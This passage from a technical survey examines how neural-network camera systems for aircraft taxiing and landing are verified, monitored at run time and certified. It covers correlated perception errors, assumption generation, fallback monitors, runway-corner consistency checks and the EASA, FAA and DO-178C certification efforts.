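The same problem arises for self-driving cars. According to *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020), overestimates of distance are likely to be positively correlated at adjacent times. In simulations for *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car that often failed to detect another vehicle could still avoid a collision if each gap in detection was short. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety case for automated driving, notes that hazards arise from sequences of misperceptions,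 while a network processes single frames. It proposes an explicit formula to link the probability of a misperception in one frame to the probability of a hazardous sequence. The taxiing model links them by simple multiplication.

### Separate tables for bright and dark images

The same research group addressed part of this problem in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*. They divided Boeing's images into bright and dark sets and made a separate table for each. The network put the heading in the correct cell for 91.25% of bright images but 53.87% of dark ones. When the aircraft was centered and pointing right, the network judged it to be centered and pointing left in one bright image and 23 dark ones. The new tables also count position and heading errors together, so the analysis no longer assumes they are independent.

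The model keeps the light constant for 20 steps at a time. The table below gives the chance of failure over 40 steps, where failure means leaving the taxiway or turning too far. The aircraft has at least a 90% chance of starting centered and straight, and the calculation assumes the worst case for all other starts.

| Light | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
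| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Drawn again at every step | 30.7% |

The last row shows the original method with a single table, which gives a risk of about 31%. This is close to the average for a mix of bright and dark images. The two heading accuracies combine to the original 70% if about 43% of the images are bright, and weighting the all-bright and all-dark risks in the same way gives about 33%. But hardly any real run would have a risk near 31%, because the light seldom changes from one image to the next. A run in good light would have a tenth of that risk, and a run in the dark almost twice as much.

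Persistent lighting makes little difference to this average because the failures are so common. In the dark, many runs would fail more than once if they could continue, but each run counts as only one failure. With rare failures or short runs, the effect would be closer to the one in the shadow example.

The estimated risk depends heavily on which images count as representative. If only 10% of taxiing took place in the dark, the same weighting would give a risk of about 8%.

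An operator often can't predict how the light will change. The paper therefore proves a rule for combining blocks of 20 steps. If the chance of failure in each block is at most ε, and each block leaves the aircraft in a condition where this limit still holds for the next one, then the chance over k blocks is at most

1 − (1 − ε)<sup>k</sup>

For bright light and a suitable starting condition, the team proved this with ε = 0.01, so the limit is about 10% after ten blocks. For any mixture of bright and dark blocks, the smallest ε they report is 0.306, which gives a limit of over 50% after two blocks. The team says to take the high absolute figures "with a grain of salt" because the model is so abstract.

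Within a block, errors are still independent from step to step. Splitting the images by brightness also wouldn't isolate the aircraft's shadow, which is strongest under a clear sky. An engineer would have to identify each persistent cause of error and collect a separate set of images for it, and could easily miss one.

### Coarse cells and unfamiliar conditions

Two later methods deal with other assumptions behind the table, although nobody has yet applied them to an aircraft. The first concerns each cell's error rate, which is an average. The aircraft may stay in a part of the cell where the network does much worse, and Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* that confidence intervals alone don't cover this.

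They tested their remedy on a car that brakes for an obstacle. In one experiment, the chance of detecting the obstacle fell from 73% at 25 m to 27% at 45 m, so a single cell covering that range would have hidden a large difference. They first calculate a confidence interval for each cell, then fit a smooth curve to the detection rate and widen the interval by the amount the curve changes within the cell. With this widening, the calculated range included the true safety probability for every cell width they tried, but without it, only for very small cells. Smaller cells contain fewer images, so their confidence intervals are wider. The guarantee requires the fitted curve to vary at least as much as the true detection rate.

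The other method checks whether a table made in one place still applies in another. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, also start with an interval for each error rate and calculate the highest risk within those intervals. They then collect data in the new environment and estimate the probability that the new error rates lie within the old intervals.

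For example, suppose the interval for a given error is 8% to 13%, and the network makes that error on 30 of 150 images (20%) at a new airport. The true rate there is almost certainly above 13%, so the old risk figure is no longer well supported. If the new rates are consistent with their intervals, the result gives a confidence level and a minimum probability of safety, such as 95% confidence that the chance of a safe run is at least 99%.

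The method reliably distinguished familiar from changed conditions in tests on a simulated waypoint task and a car that has to climb a hill. It summarizes the cells by their median because the minimum is too sensitive to cells with little data. On a taxiway, however, the median could hide the most important problem. If a new airport matched the old table nearly everywhere but differed at a runway crossing, the median would barely change.

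### Running the whole loop many times

An engineer can avoid using the table by running the complete system in a simulator and counting how many runs leave the taxiway. Each run includes whatever shadows and markings the simulator draws, for as long as they last. The runs need to be independent of one another, but the images within a run do not.

*SAVER* applies this idea to the small taxi network. Random noise alters every pixel of the reduced image, and the aircraft starts with a heading error of 10° as well as its 5 m offset. The aircraft must be within 1 m of the centerline after 100 m with a probability of at least 90%.

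The toolbox offers two ways to choose the number of runs. In the first, the engineer picks the largest acceptable error ε in the estimated probability and the acceptable chance β of exceeding it. The number of runs must then be at least

N = ln(2/β) / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001, this gives 381 runs, which took two hours. The second method needs 126 runs for the same β. It uses the largest distance in those runs as the limit and guarantees with 99.9% confidence that at least 90% of future runs will stay within it.

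The system did not meet the requirement. The 1 m limit would have to grow by 0.9 m according to the first method and by 1.25 m according to the second. The smaller figure has a weaker guarantee, because the estimated probability could be off by 0.1, so as few as 80% of runs might stay within 1.9 m. The full 90% guarantee applies only to the 2.25 m limit. Without added noise, all 400 runs by Julian and colleagues ended within about 1 m of the line.

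Random noise is also a milder test than the deliberately chosen pixel changes used to stress-test the same network. Guaranteeing 99.9% instead of 90% with the second method takes 12,510 runs, or about 66 hours at the same speed. PRISM can calculate much smaller probabilities in a fraction of a second, but only by relying on the independence assumption that simulation avoids.

### Deriving what the network has to get right

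All these risk figures depend on the images used to calculate them. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) instead calculated which estimates would keep the aircraft safe, whatever images the camera captures. They again used a coarse model of TaxiNet's controller and the aircraft's movement, this time with as few as three position cells.

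The weakest assumption is the least demanding condition on the network that still guarantees safety. To calculate it, the team first confirms that the aircraft never fails if every estimate is correct. They then allow the network to give any estimate at any time and work backward from the failures to find the sequences of estimates that cause them. The remaining sequences make up the weakest assumption.

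The assumption tolerates many mistakes. Suppose the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 m to the right of the centerline and pointing more than 11.66° to the right. The network may then give any of three answers:

- The aircraft is in the center and pointing right.
- It is on the right and pointing straight.
- It is on the right and pointing right.

Only the last is correct, but all three make the controller turn left. Developers could test or train a network against such conditions instead of requiring it to be accurate everywhere. According to the paper, the industry partner uses these conditions to help work out the network's requirements.

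The team also derived a version that refers only to the network's estimates, so that software can check it during operation and stop the system when an estimate violates it. This check has seven states for three position cells and 301 states for 101 cells. The larger check took about 82 seconds to generate. PRISM confirmed that, in the model with the check, the aircraft never leaves the taxiway or turns too far.

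This guarantee needs no assumptions about light, shadows or the independence of errors, but it does rely on the model of the aircraft. The check starts from a known position, and each command in the model has exactly one result, so the aircraft's position can be calculated from the commands alone. The seven states are the seven combinations of position and heading that the aircraft can safely reach. A real aircraft also responds to wind, slope and tire slip, so after a while the commands would no longer be enough to calculate its true position.

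The safe system may also stop often. The team calculated from the earlier table of errors that the chance of violating the assumption approaches 100% as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. This calculation again assumes that errors are independent. If they cluster, the stops will cluster too, and an airport might have none for most of the day and then many in the same hour of bad light.

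## Monitors and fallback controllers that act during operation

Engineers can also leave the network unverified and surround it with simpler software that they can verify, a design called run-time assurance. This software monitors the aircraft or the network during operation, and when it detects a problem, it slows the aircraft, stops it or hands control to something else. This design can tolerate any number of faults in the network as long as the monitor detects their effects in time and the fallback works.

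### An untrusted function and a trusted fallback

The aviation standard for this design is ASTM F3269, which first appeared in 2017 and covers unmanned aircraft. The paper *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, describes a draft of the second edition. Engineers from Boeing, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the German Aerospace Center helped write the paper, which traces the idea to the "simplex" architecture of the late 1990s, in which a simple, reliable controller protects a high-performance one.

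The standard calls the network a "complex function", meaning one that cannot be certified in the usual way. A safety monitor checks the aircraft's behavior, the network's output or both. If it detects misbehavior, a switch gives control to a recovery function, which may simply brake. The monitor, switch and recovery function must all meet the assurance level that the network's task requires, so a critical steering task needs a monitor with the highest assurance level.

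The designer must also check that, for every speed, place and condition in which the network will operate, a monitor can detect misbehavior and a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designer must add it or forbid operation there.

The monitor must act early enough for the recovery to work. Suppose the recovery is to brake in a straight line at 2 m/s² from 25 knots, the taxi speed in the example from *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*. The aircraft needs about 41 m to stop, and with a heading error of 5° it moves 3.6 m sideways while stopping. If the runway edge is 10 m from the centerline, the monitor must act before the aircraft is 6.4 m from the centerline. From 5 m/s, the aircraft stops in about 6 m and moves only half a meter sideways.

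This design also makes repair easier. The safety argument doesn't depend on the network's weights, so engineers can retrain the network without redoing the argument. One aim of the second edition is to minimize the new certification work each network upgrade requires.

### The Collins Aerospace demonstration

Collins Aerospace and its partners applied a run-time assurance architecture to Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) lists four things a monitor can watch: the network's inputs, its internal state, its outputs and the state of the aircraft. The demonstration has three monitors that estimate the cross-track error without the network, and one that checks the network's input.

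| Monitor | Method | Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the measured velocity | Preferred |
| Computer vision | Finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection | When GPS is unavailable or less accurate; also resets the GPS position |
| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations | When both others are unavailable |
| Confidence | Checks whether the image resembles the training data | To let the system recover from a temporary slowdown or halt |

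Drift explains much of this order. A constant error of 0.05 m/s in the sideways velocity adds 3 m to the position error after a minute, so the GPS estimate needs an occasional reset. The inertial monitor integrates acceleration twice to get position, so a constant error of 0.01 m/s² causes a position error of 0.5 m after 10 seconds but 18 m after a minute.

A monitor selector picks the estimate with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager uses it to issue one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. The choice depends on where the aircraft is now and where it would stop if it braked. The team generated both components from formal specifications, with a proof that they are correct. It also modeled the whole architecture and checked the model with a tool called AGREE. Each component in the model has a contract stating what it assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its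 outputs. AGREE checks that the contracts fit together and imply the requirement for the whole system. It takes the assumptions about the sensors as given, so it can't show that the GPS error stays within its stated limit.

The team used badly trained networks to provoke failures. A network trained only on morning images behaved unsafely when taxiing at 4 p.m. without the monitors, but the system intervened and kept the aircraft safe when they were running. The monitors also intervened in a noon test of a network trained only on afternoon images, and signaled the aircraft to slow or halt because of its predicted position.

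Cofer's slides don't specify whether these runs took place in a simulator or on Boeing's small test aircraft, though the times of day suggest a simulator. The slides show individual runs without counting missed dangers or unnecessary stops, so they show that the design can work but not how reliable it is. A network trained for the wrong half of the day is also easier to catch than one that fails at a single runway crossing.

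The team later used the same architecture for collision avoidance. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) shows a set-up with two Boeing test aircraft, one acting as the intruder, and again includes a deliberately defective network. The software predicts the aircraft's path under the network's plan and under a backup plan, then selects one of the two plans. Monitoring is easier here than in taxiing because the intruder broadcasts its position by radio and the software needs no camera.

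### Rules that cover several seconds

He and Schumann, in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, watch a taxiing network in the X-Plane simulator with 28 rules, many of them about how signals change over time. For example:

- The aircraft must not stay near the right edge while pointing right for more than 10 seconds.
- The network's estimates must not freeze for long or jump around.
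- The system may operate only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m.
- If dirt covers certain parts of the lens, a second network must take over.

The permitted hours come from simulated runs in which the system's success rate dropped after 2 p.m. The network had been trained only on images from 9 a.m., and the aircraft's shadow caused errors, as it had in the TaxiNet version that Fremont and colleagues tested. A clock is about the simplest monitor possible, and it prevents this failure without analyzing the image. The rule about dirt is useful because the first network does better overall but fails when dirt covers a few critical spots, while the second is less sensitive to dirt.

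The rule about frozen estimates would catch the stuck estimate in the first section's example. But the 10-second rule relies on the network's estimates of position and heading. If the network places the aircraft on the wrong side of the centerline, the rule never applies. The rules compare those estimates with a position from the navigation system only at the start of the run, so they could all miss an error that builds up gradually. He and Schumann don't report how often their monitor missed failures or raised false alarms.

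### A running probability of staying near the centerline

In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Erfan Asaadi, Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai define an assurance measure as the probability that a stated property holds. For taxiing, the property is that the aircraft is less than 2 m from the centerline. They calculate this probability while the aircraft taxis, instead of applying fixed rules.

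The calculation uses a dynamic Bayesian network, a set of linked probability tables that the software updates as new data arrive. The model divides the true cross-track error into nine intervals and gives each a probability based on the previous position, the taxiing network's two estimates, the camera image and a flag for unusual images. A group of 280 decision trees interprets the image for the model by estimating the position independently of the taxiing network. The model also predicts the error over the next two seconds, roughly how long the aircraft would take to leave the runway after passing the 2 m limit.

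The property counts as violated when the probability of being at least 2 m out reaches 30%. The team and its industry partners chose this threshold by judgment, to balance the risk of leaving the runway against that of stopping too often. The system turns the result into a command to continue, slow down or stop.

The table compares the measure with the simplest alternative, relying on the taxiing network's own estimate. A violation means that the aircraft was actually at least 2 m from the centerline, and a false alarm is an alarm raised when the aircraft was closer than that. All the data come from a flight simulator.

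| Test conditions | Violations caught by the network | Violations caught by the measure | False alarms from the network | False alarms from the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A, clear, 7:30 a.m. | 95% | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Network A, clear, 10:15 a.m. | 87% | 100% | 17% | 0% |
| Network A, overcast, 7:30 a.m. | 85% | 100% | 13% | 0% |
| Network B, overcast, 12:15 p.m. | 1% | 99% | 0% | 20% |
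| Network B, clear, 11:45 a.m. | 20% | 80% | 0% | 2% |

Network A was trained on afternoon images and network B on images taken in clear weather. The measure is most useful in the fourth row, where network B almost always estimated that the aircraft was within 2 m of the centerline when it was actually further out. But the measure also gave a false alarm in a fifth of the safe situations in that row. Even the 2% false-alarm rate in the last row is high for software that runs continuously, since three independent checks a second would produce a false alarm about every 17 seconds.

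The perfect scores for network A are less impressive than they look because the decision trees learned from the same simulator that supplied the test images, and the paper doesn't report how many violations each test contained.

The threshold may also be too high for unfamiliar conditions. When the data are unlike the training data, the model is designed to spread its probability evenly over the possible positions. Seven of the nine intervals lie within 2 m, so if each is equally likely, the probability of a violation is 2/9, or 22%. This is below the 30% threshold, so the system would raise no alarm even when its output gave no information about the aircraft's position. A separate rule that slows the aircraft whenever the probabilities are nearly even would cover this case.

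### Checking the runway corners against each other

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts a check from satellite navigation to landing. A GPS receiver usually receives signals from more satellites than it needs to calculate its position. If one satellite sends a bad signal, no single position fits all the measurements, and the receiver can detect the conflict. The landing system applies the same check using runway corners instead of satellites.

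The network locates the four corners and gives an uncertainty for each, such as 1 pixel. Training penalizes large errors and uncertainties that are too high or too low. On 1,261 validation images, three versions of the network had average errors between 0.5 and 0.8 pixels. They ran at 30 to 60 images per second on an ordinary laptop. The team analyzed one version's uncertainties in detail and found them close to the actual errors but slightly too small, so it suggests increasing them by about 20%.

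The check has four steps:

1. Find the aircraft pose that best fits the four corners.
2. Calculate where the corners should appear from that pose.
3. Divide each difference from the network's estimate by its uncertainty, square it and add the results.
4. Reject the image if the sum is too large.

Four corners give eight coordinates and the pose has six unknowns, which leaves two degrees of freedom for the check. If the errors are normally distributed with the stated uncertainties, the sum exceeds 13.8 in only 0.1% of good images. At 30 images per second, that is one false alarm about every 33 seconds. If the real errors are 20% larger than stated, the rate rises to about 0.8%, or one every four seconds, so good calibration matters as much for availability as for safety.

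As printed, the paper's algorithm reverses the final comparison and would reject the images that fit best. The accompanying text makes the intended comparison clear.

To test the check, the team shifted the far end of the runway in the network's real estimates by 184 m, an error the network had made on one image. A graph in the paper shows the resulting sums clearly separated from those for unaltered estimates, but the paper gives no detection or false-alarm rates. The test used still images and a single kind of large error, without a simulated or real landing.

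The check cannot detect an error in which all four corners shift in a way that matches a real movement of the aircraft, because a wrong pose then fits them perfectly. The team acknowledges that the check gets weaker as the corner errors become more correlated. For example, if a network located the wrong one of two parallel runways with the same dimensions, the corners would agree with each other and the aircraft would approach the wrong runway.

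*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* adds a protection level, which is a limit on the error that could remain after the image passes the check. Without further assumptions, this limit would be infinite, because the check cannot detect some errors. The method therefore uses a fixed list of possible faults, such as one wrong corner, and gives each a probability. It then calculates a protection level that holds with a required probability even if one of these faults escapes detection. If the protection level exceeds the largest error allowed for the landing, the system signals that it is unavailable and the aircraft relies on other instruments.

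The number of runway points therefore affects availability. Under the limits given earlier for a distance of 1 km, a landing that could tolerate an error of 50 m could use images with 20 points but not images with four, even when the network's estimate was correct.

### Monitoring the features inside a landing network

A monitor can also check activity inside the network. Păsăreanu and colleagues did this for taxiing with rules about neuron values. For landing, Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues trust the network's estimate only after checking that the network has found features that resemble a runway (*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, 2026).

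Their network divides the image into 256 patches and represents each as a list of 384 numbers. The team wrote each list as a combination of at most eight features from a dictionary of 512 that an algorithm had learned from the network's data. Some features respond to runway edges, threshold markings or the horizon, and others to the colors and textures of a particular image source.

To separate content features from style features automatically, the team compared images from a flight simulator and three satellite image services. It classified the half of the features that occurred most evenly across the four sources as content, and the rest as style. Content features made up 82% of the total weight in the network's final calculation, which is reassuring. However, this percentage doesn't show which network is more accurate, because a version the team had trained from scratch scored 80% even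 though its average error was 7.4 pixels instead of 4.4.

The monitor checks which of 34 selected features are present in an image and adds up their weights. Features can only increase confidence, so an image with none of them fails by default. The team tested the monitor on crops of the same photographs, some with the runway inside and some with all four runway corners outside. Given a random crop of each kind, the monitor scored the one with the runway higher 96% of the time, an AUROC of 0.96.

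The paper reports no false-alarm rate because it doesn't set an alarm threshold. If the scores for good and bad images followed bell curves of equal width, a monitor with this AUROC would have to reject about 20% of the good images to catch 95% of the bad ones. That would be too many for a monitor that rejects images one at a time.

The test is also easier than the task in flight, where the monitor would have to detect wrong estimates while the runway is in view. The network's median error was 1.9 pixels, and the team notes that errors above 2 pixels can shift the estimated position by hundreds of meters. A large share of the test images must have had errors of about that size, but the experiment doesn't show whether the monitor would catch them. All four sources may also share a property such as clear skies, in which case the method would wrongly treat features that depend on that property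 as content.

### Whether a monitor can be simpler than the network

Cofer asks whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is hard for camera-based systems. Traditional monitors work well when they can measure the system's state, but there is no simple alternative to a neural network for interpreting an image, and a rule about neuron values means little to a safety engineer.

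Some monitors check the operating conditions, others check for images unlike the training data, and others are designed to predict the network's errors. The first two kinds can miss errors, because a network sometimes fails on familiar images in permitted conditions. They can also reject unfamiliar images that the network would have handled correctly. Only the third kind targets wrong estimates directly, and these monitors usually have to be trained on data too.

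A network's errors are easier to correct in collision avoidance, where the right advice can be listed in a complete table, than in systems that use runway images, for which no such table could exist. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) compares a small collision-avoidance network with the complete table and stores every case in which they differ. In the best designs, the network is right for at least 97% of the table and a small lookup table corrects the rest, so the combined system is correct at every point of the grid.

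The taxiing monitors avoid the problem by using GPS and accelerometers, which need no image and produce data that conventional software can process. One reason to use GPS for monitoring but not for steering is that a monitor can be less accurate than the network. An error of 2 m would be too large for following the centerline within 1.5 m, but a monitor with that error could still stop the aircraft from reaching an edge 10 m away if it acted early enough.

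Separate sensors also reduce the chance that one cause will make both the network and the monitor fail. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* lists hidden centerline markings as a possible cause of a runway departure. A computer-vision monitor that relies on the same markings would fail together with the network. The 280 decision trees in the assurance measure might also fail, because they process the same image. The trees are also learned, and Asaadi and colleagues left verification of the monitor's software to future work.

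The landing check is simple, using only geometry and a little statistics, but it depends on the network's own uncertainty estimates. Valentin and colleagues warn that a network can be confident and badly wrong in unfamiliar conditions. The check detects such an error only if the corner positions are also inconsistent with each other.

### False alarms and unnecessary stops

A stationary aircraft on an active runway is a hazard, and Cofer lists avoiding unnecessary stops among the requirements for the demonstration. The slow command is the main way to avoid them. It shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, so in many doubtful cases the aircraft does not have to stop. Using several monitors also helps, because the aircraft can continue when one of them loses its signal.

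When failures are rare, even an accurate monitor can raise far more false alarms than real ones. If the network is dangerously wrong in one image out of 10,000, a monitor that catches 99% of these errors but also rejects 1% of good images will give about 100 false alarms for every real one. A crew that receives so many will probably start to ignore them, and an automatic system will keep braking unnecessarily.

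He and Schumann reduce false alarms by tolerating short, infrequent violations of their rules, but this also delays the response to real faults. If the monitor needs five bad images in a row at one image per second, an aircraft moving at 5 m/s rolls about 20 m between the first and the fifth. Waiting also does little to prevent false alarms with a lasting cause, such as an unusual but harmless shadow. If the system switches back to the network too readily, the aircraft may alternate between the network and the fallback, so He and Schumann limit how often the system may switch.

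A landing aircraft can't stop in the air, so its fallback is to use other instruments or abandon the approach. Developers want camera-based landing partly for places where GPS is jammed or unreliable. In those places, a monitor or fallback that needs GPS would be unavailable when the aircraft depends most on its camera. A false alarm there could also force the aircraft to abandon a safe landing.

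## What certification asks for and how much of it these studies supply

An airline can't let a network steer its aircraft until a regulator has certified the design. For ordinary airborne software, regulators in the United States and Europe accept the DO-178C standard as the basis for approval. It assumes that engineers write software from explicit requirements, but they don't make neural networks that way.

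### Tracing code to requirements

DO-178C sorts software into levels by the worst effect a failure could have. Level A covers catastrophic failures, level B hazardous ones, level C major ones, level D minor ones, and level E those with no effect on safety. Level D has 26 objectives and level A has 71.

Many of the objectives concern traceability. Engineers write requirements, refine them into more detailed ones and then write the code. They record which code and tests correspond to each requirement, so that the links can be followed in either direction. They have to remove or justify any code that matches no requirement, because it may do something nobody has checked.

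The short controller in the taxiing loop fits this scheme well. Suppose a requirement sets the steering angle at −0.74p − 0.44θ. One line of code implements it, a colleague can check that line against the requirement by reading both, and a test with p = 2 m and θ = 5° should return −3.68°.

A requirement could limit the error in the network's estimate of p to 1 m, but engineers can't point to the weights that implement it, because nearly every weight affects nearly every estimate of p and θ. They also can't tell by reading a weight whether it is wrong. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* lists this among the main obstacles to approval. It was written by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace.

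DO-178C also requires engineers to measure how much of the code their tests run. At level C the tests must run every statement, and at level B they must also produce both outcomes of every decision. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test can reach 100% coverage of a network's code. The same line of code typically computes all 32 ReLUs of the small taxi network, so one image that turns some on and leaves others off covers both outcomes, even though billions of other on-off combinations remain untested.

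More testing can't supply the remaining evidence that certification requires. Valentin and colleagues explain that aviation aims for at most one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. They add that it is hard to tell from test results whether a network has learned to recognize runways or relies on accidental features of the images.

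### Rules still in draft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants to fill the gap with "learning assurance". Since nobody can check the weights one by one, developers have to show that they chose the data well, trained the network properly and tested the result. Engineers usually draw software development as a V, down from requirements to code and back up through tests. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, developers must, among other things:

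- check that the data are complete, correctly labeled and representative of the conditions of use;
- measure performance on data kept separate from training;
- put a number on how much worse the network might do on new inputs;
- show that the network still performs as well after they move it to the aircraft's computer.

EASA also classifies AI systems by the pilot's role. Level 1 systems assist people, level 2 systems can act automatically under human oversight, and level 3 systems may run with little or no human involvement. These levels are independent of the A to E levels, which rate the harm a failure could cause.

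None of this is binding yet, as the table shows.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's proposed rules, NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed in March; responses still pending in September | General requirements for systems that assist or cooperate with people |
| EASA's concept paper, Issue 03 | Proposed version; comments closed on August 12 | Guidance, now including level 3 |
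| Joint standard ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, due on December 31 | Networks that stop learning before use, up to level C |
| FAA roadmap | Published in 2024 | Principles for case-by-case approval |

The proposed rules, which respond to the European Union's AI Act, date from November 10, 2025, according to an EASA paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators (EASA, 2026). AVweb reported in September 2026 that EASA planned a second proposal to apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. The June 2026 draft of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) calls the final one in its current plan, also extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

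Two industry bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, are writing the joint standard. They aim to give both regulators one accepted process, as DO-178C does for ordinary software. The committee reported about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026, according to slides for a meeting with the FAA (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). By late October 2026, the target on the working group's page (EUROCAE, *WG-114*) had moved to the end of the year. A collection of worked examples is due in mid-2027.

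The limit to level C is a serious obstacle to using networks for landing. Automatic landing in fog normally requires level A, because a failure close to the ground could kill everyone on board. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as initially refusing networks at levels A and B too. The level for taxiing would depend on a safety assessment of the particular aircraft, speed and airport.

A trusted monitor with a fallback might let a designer argue that the network needs a lower assurance level. But EASA does not lower the level merely because the network is one part of a larger system, so the designer would have to show that the monitor is independent of the network. It is unclear how far EASA would accept this argument for a level A function.

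### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) starts from individual applications. A company proposes a system and agrees with the FAA, in an "issue paper", on what evidence will show that it meets the existing rules. Collins Aerospace used this process for a network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The function is level D, and the pilot can ignore the advice. The network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so engineers can check its answers against that algorithm's, but there is no such reference algorithm for runway photographs.

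The FAA has reservations about the joint standard because it concentrates on how developers made a network and less on the finished product. The agency has described six properties for which it expects requirements and evidence:

- how closely the outputs match the expected ones;
- how the network behaves inside and outside its intended conditions;
- the expected error on new inputs;
- the statistical confidence in the output;
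- how much the output changes when the input changes slightly;
- whether the data cover all valid inputs.

This approach suits formal verification because a proof applies to the finished weights. A local robustness proof directly addresses the fifth property, at least near the chosen images, and the error tables for TaxiNet address the first and third. But none of the six properties concerns the aircraft's path, so developers would have to include closed-loop proofs in the safety assessment of the whole aircraft system.

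### Studies modeled on certification

Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops camera systems for aircraft, worked with both regulators on a landing system. Its first project with EASA produced the W-shaped process and, in March 2020, a 104-page report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*. EASA describes the aim as finding out whether neural networks could be used in safety-critical functions, and in particular whether anyone could guarantee their performance.

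The report's worked example is a network that finds a runway in a camera image to guide a landing. The report covers requirements, data, training and the theory of how networks perform on new inputs. It defers most questions about the aircraft's hardware and about explaining the network's outputs. A second report in 2021 takes these up, using the detection of other aircraft as its example. Both reports mainly describe what a developer would have to show, and neither proves that any particular landing is safe.

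The FAA's report with Daedalean, *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, describes flight tests of a landing system for small aircraft. The two organizations examined whether camera guidance could serve as a backup when GPS fails, and whether EASA's process would also satisfy the FAA.

According to AIN (2024), Daedalean's landing system outputs the aircraft's position relative to the runway, its deviations from the descent path, and measures of uncertainty and validity. These outputs resemble the signals of an instrument landing system, which guides airliners to a runway with radio beams. Pilots and autopilots already use such signals, so the network is easier to fit into an existing cockpit. But accurate guidance in flight tests doesn't show what happens when an autopilot follows that guidance and a wrong estimate changes the next image, which is what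 the closed-loop proofs examine.

*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) covers DO-178C in more detail and presents a system that finds and reads airport signs in camera images. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues had built an earlier version to meet level D. To reach level C, they used two different networks, so that one can expose the other's mistakes, and managed the training data more strictly.

Christensen and colleagues cite the classifier as evidence that a network can fit the conventional process up to level C, but say that standard methods are not enough above that level. The classifier is a research example and has no regulatory approval. The argument for it depends on the two networks failing on different images. If each misreads 1% of signs and the errors are independent, both misread the same sign one time in 10,000. If half of each network's errors come from dirt that makes both networks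 misread the sign, this happens at least one time in 200, and the system can't detect the error when both give the same wrong answer.

The classifier also has an easier task than TaxiNet, because a sign has one correct reading and a wrong reading doesn't directly move the aircraft.

### Writing down where a landing system may be used

Developers who can't trace a network's output to a rule can at least state the conditions in which they expect the network to work, called its operational design domain. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), an unsigned blog summary of EASA's June draft, reports that EASA treats this domain as a "proxy" for traceability.

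*LARD 2.0*, a dataset by researchers at IRT Saint Exupéry, Airbus, Thales and two French public bodies, includes such a description for the approach to a runway:

| Quantity | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance before the start of the runway | 6,000 to 280 m |
| Sideways angle from the centerline | Up to 3° either way |
| Descent angle | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Pitch | 15° nose-down to 5° nose-up |
| Roll | Up to 30° either way when far out, 10° in the last segment |
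| Yaw | Up to 24° either way when far out, 18.5° in the last segment |
| Markings | Stripes at the start of the runway |
| Weather | Optimal |

The last segment begins 2,500 m from the runway. The position ranges form a cone. At a distance of 6,000 m, the aircraft may be up to 314 m to either side of the centerline and between about 200 and 570 m high. At 280 m, it may be up to 15 m to either side and between 18 and 53 m high. The domain ends there, so it doesn't cover touchdown.

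The description specifies the cone exactly but the conditions less precisely. It sets no range for the sun's angle or the scene's brightness, which together determined whether the landings studied by Li, Yang and colleagues were safe. The team kept to good weather partly because some of its image sources can't simulate night or bad weather.

The images come from three satellite image services and two flight simulators. The team started with the world's 300 busiest airports and kept 260, dropping those with poor imagery. For each of about 980 runways, it drew ten random positions in each of three distance segments and rendered them in all five sources. About a quarter of the almost 150,000 expected images failed quality checks, leaving around 110,000.

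Ten images are very few for one segment of one runway. Six numbers describe the camera's position and angles, and halving each one's range gives 64 combinations, so ten images leave at least 54 empty. But before the quality checks, all the runways together provide about 150 images per combination and source, so the dataset covers camera positions well only if a network behaves much the same from one runway to the next.

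The team tests this by training on images from half of the airports and testing on images from the other half, so no runway appears in both sets. This is a harder test than the one for the retrained TaxiNet versions, whose training and test images came from the same runway.

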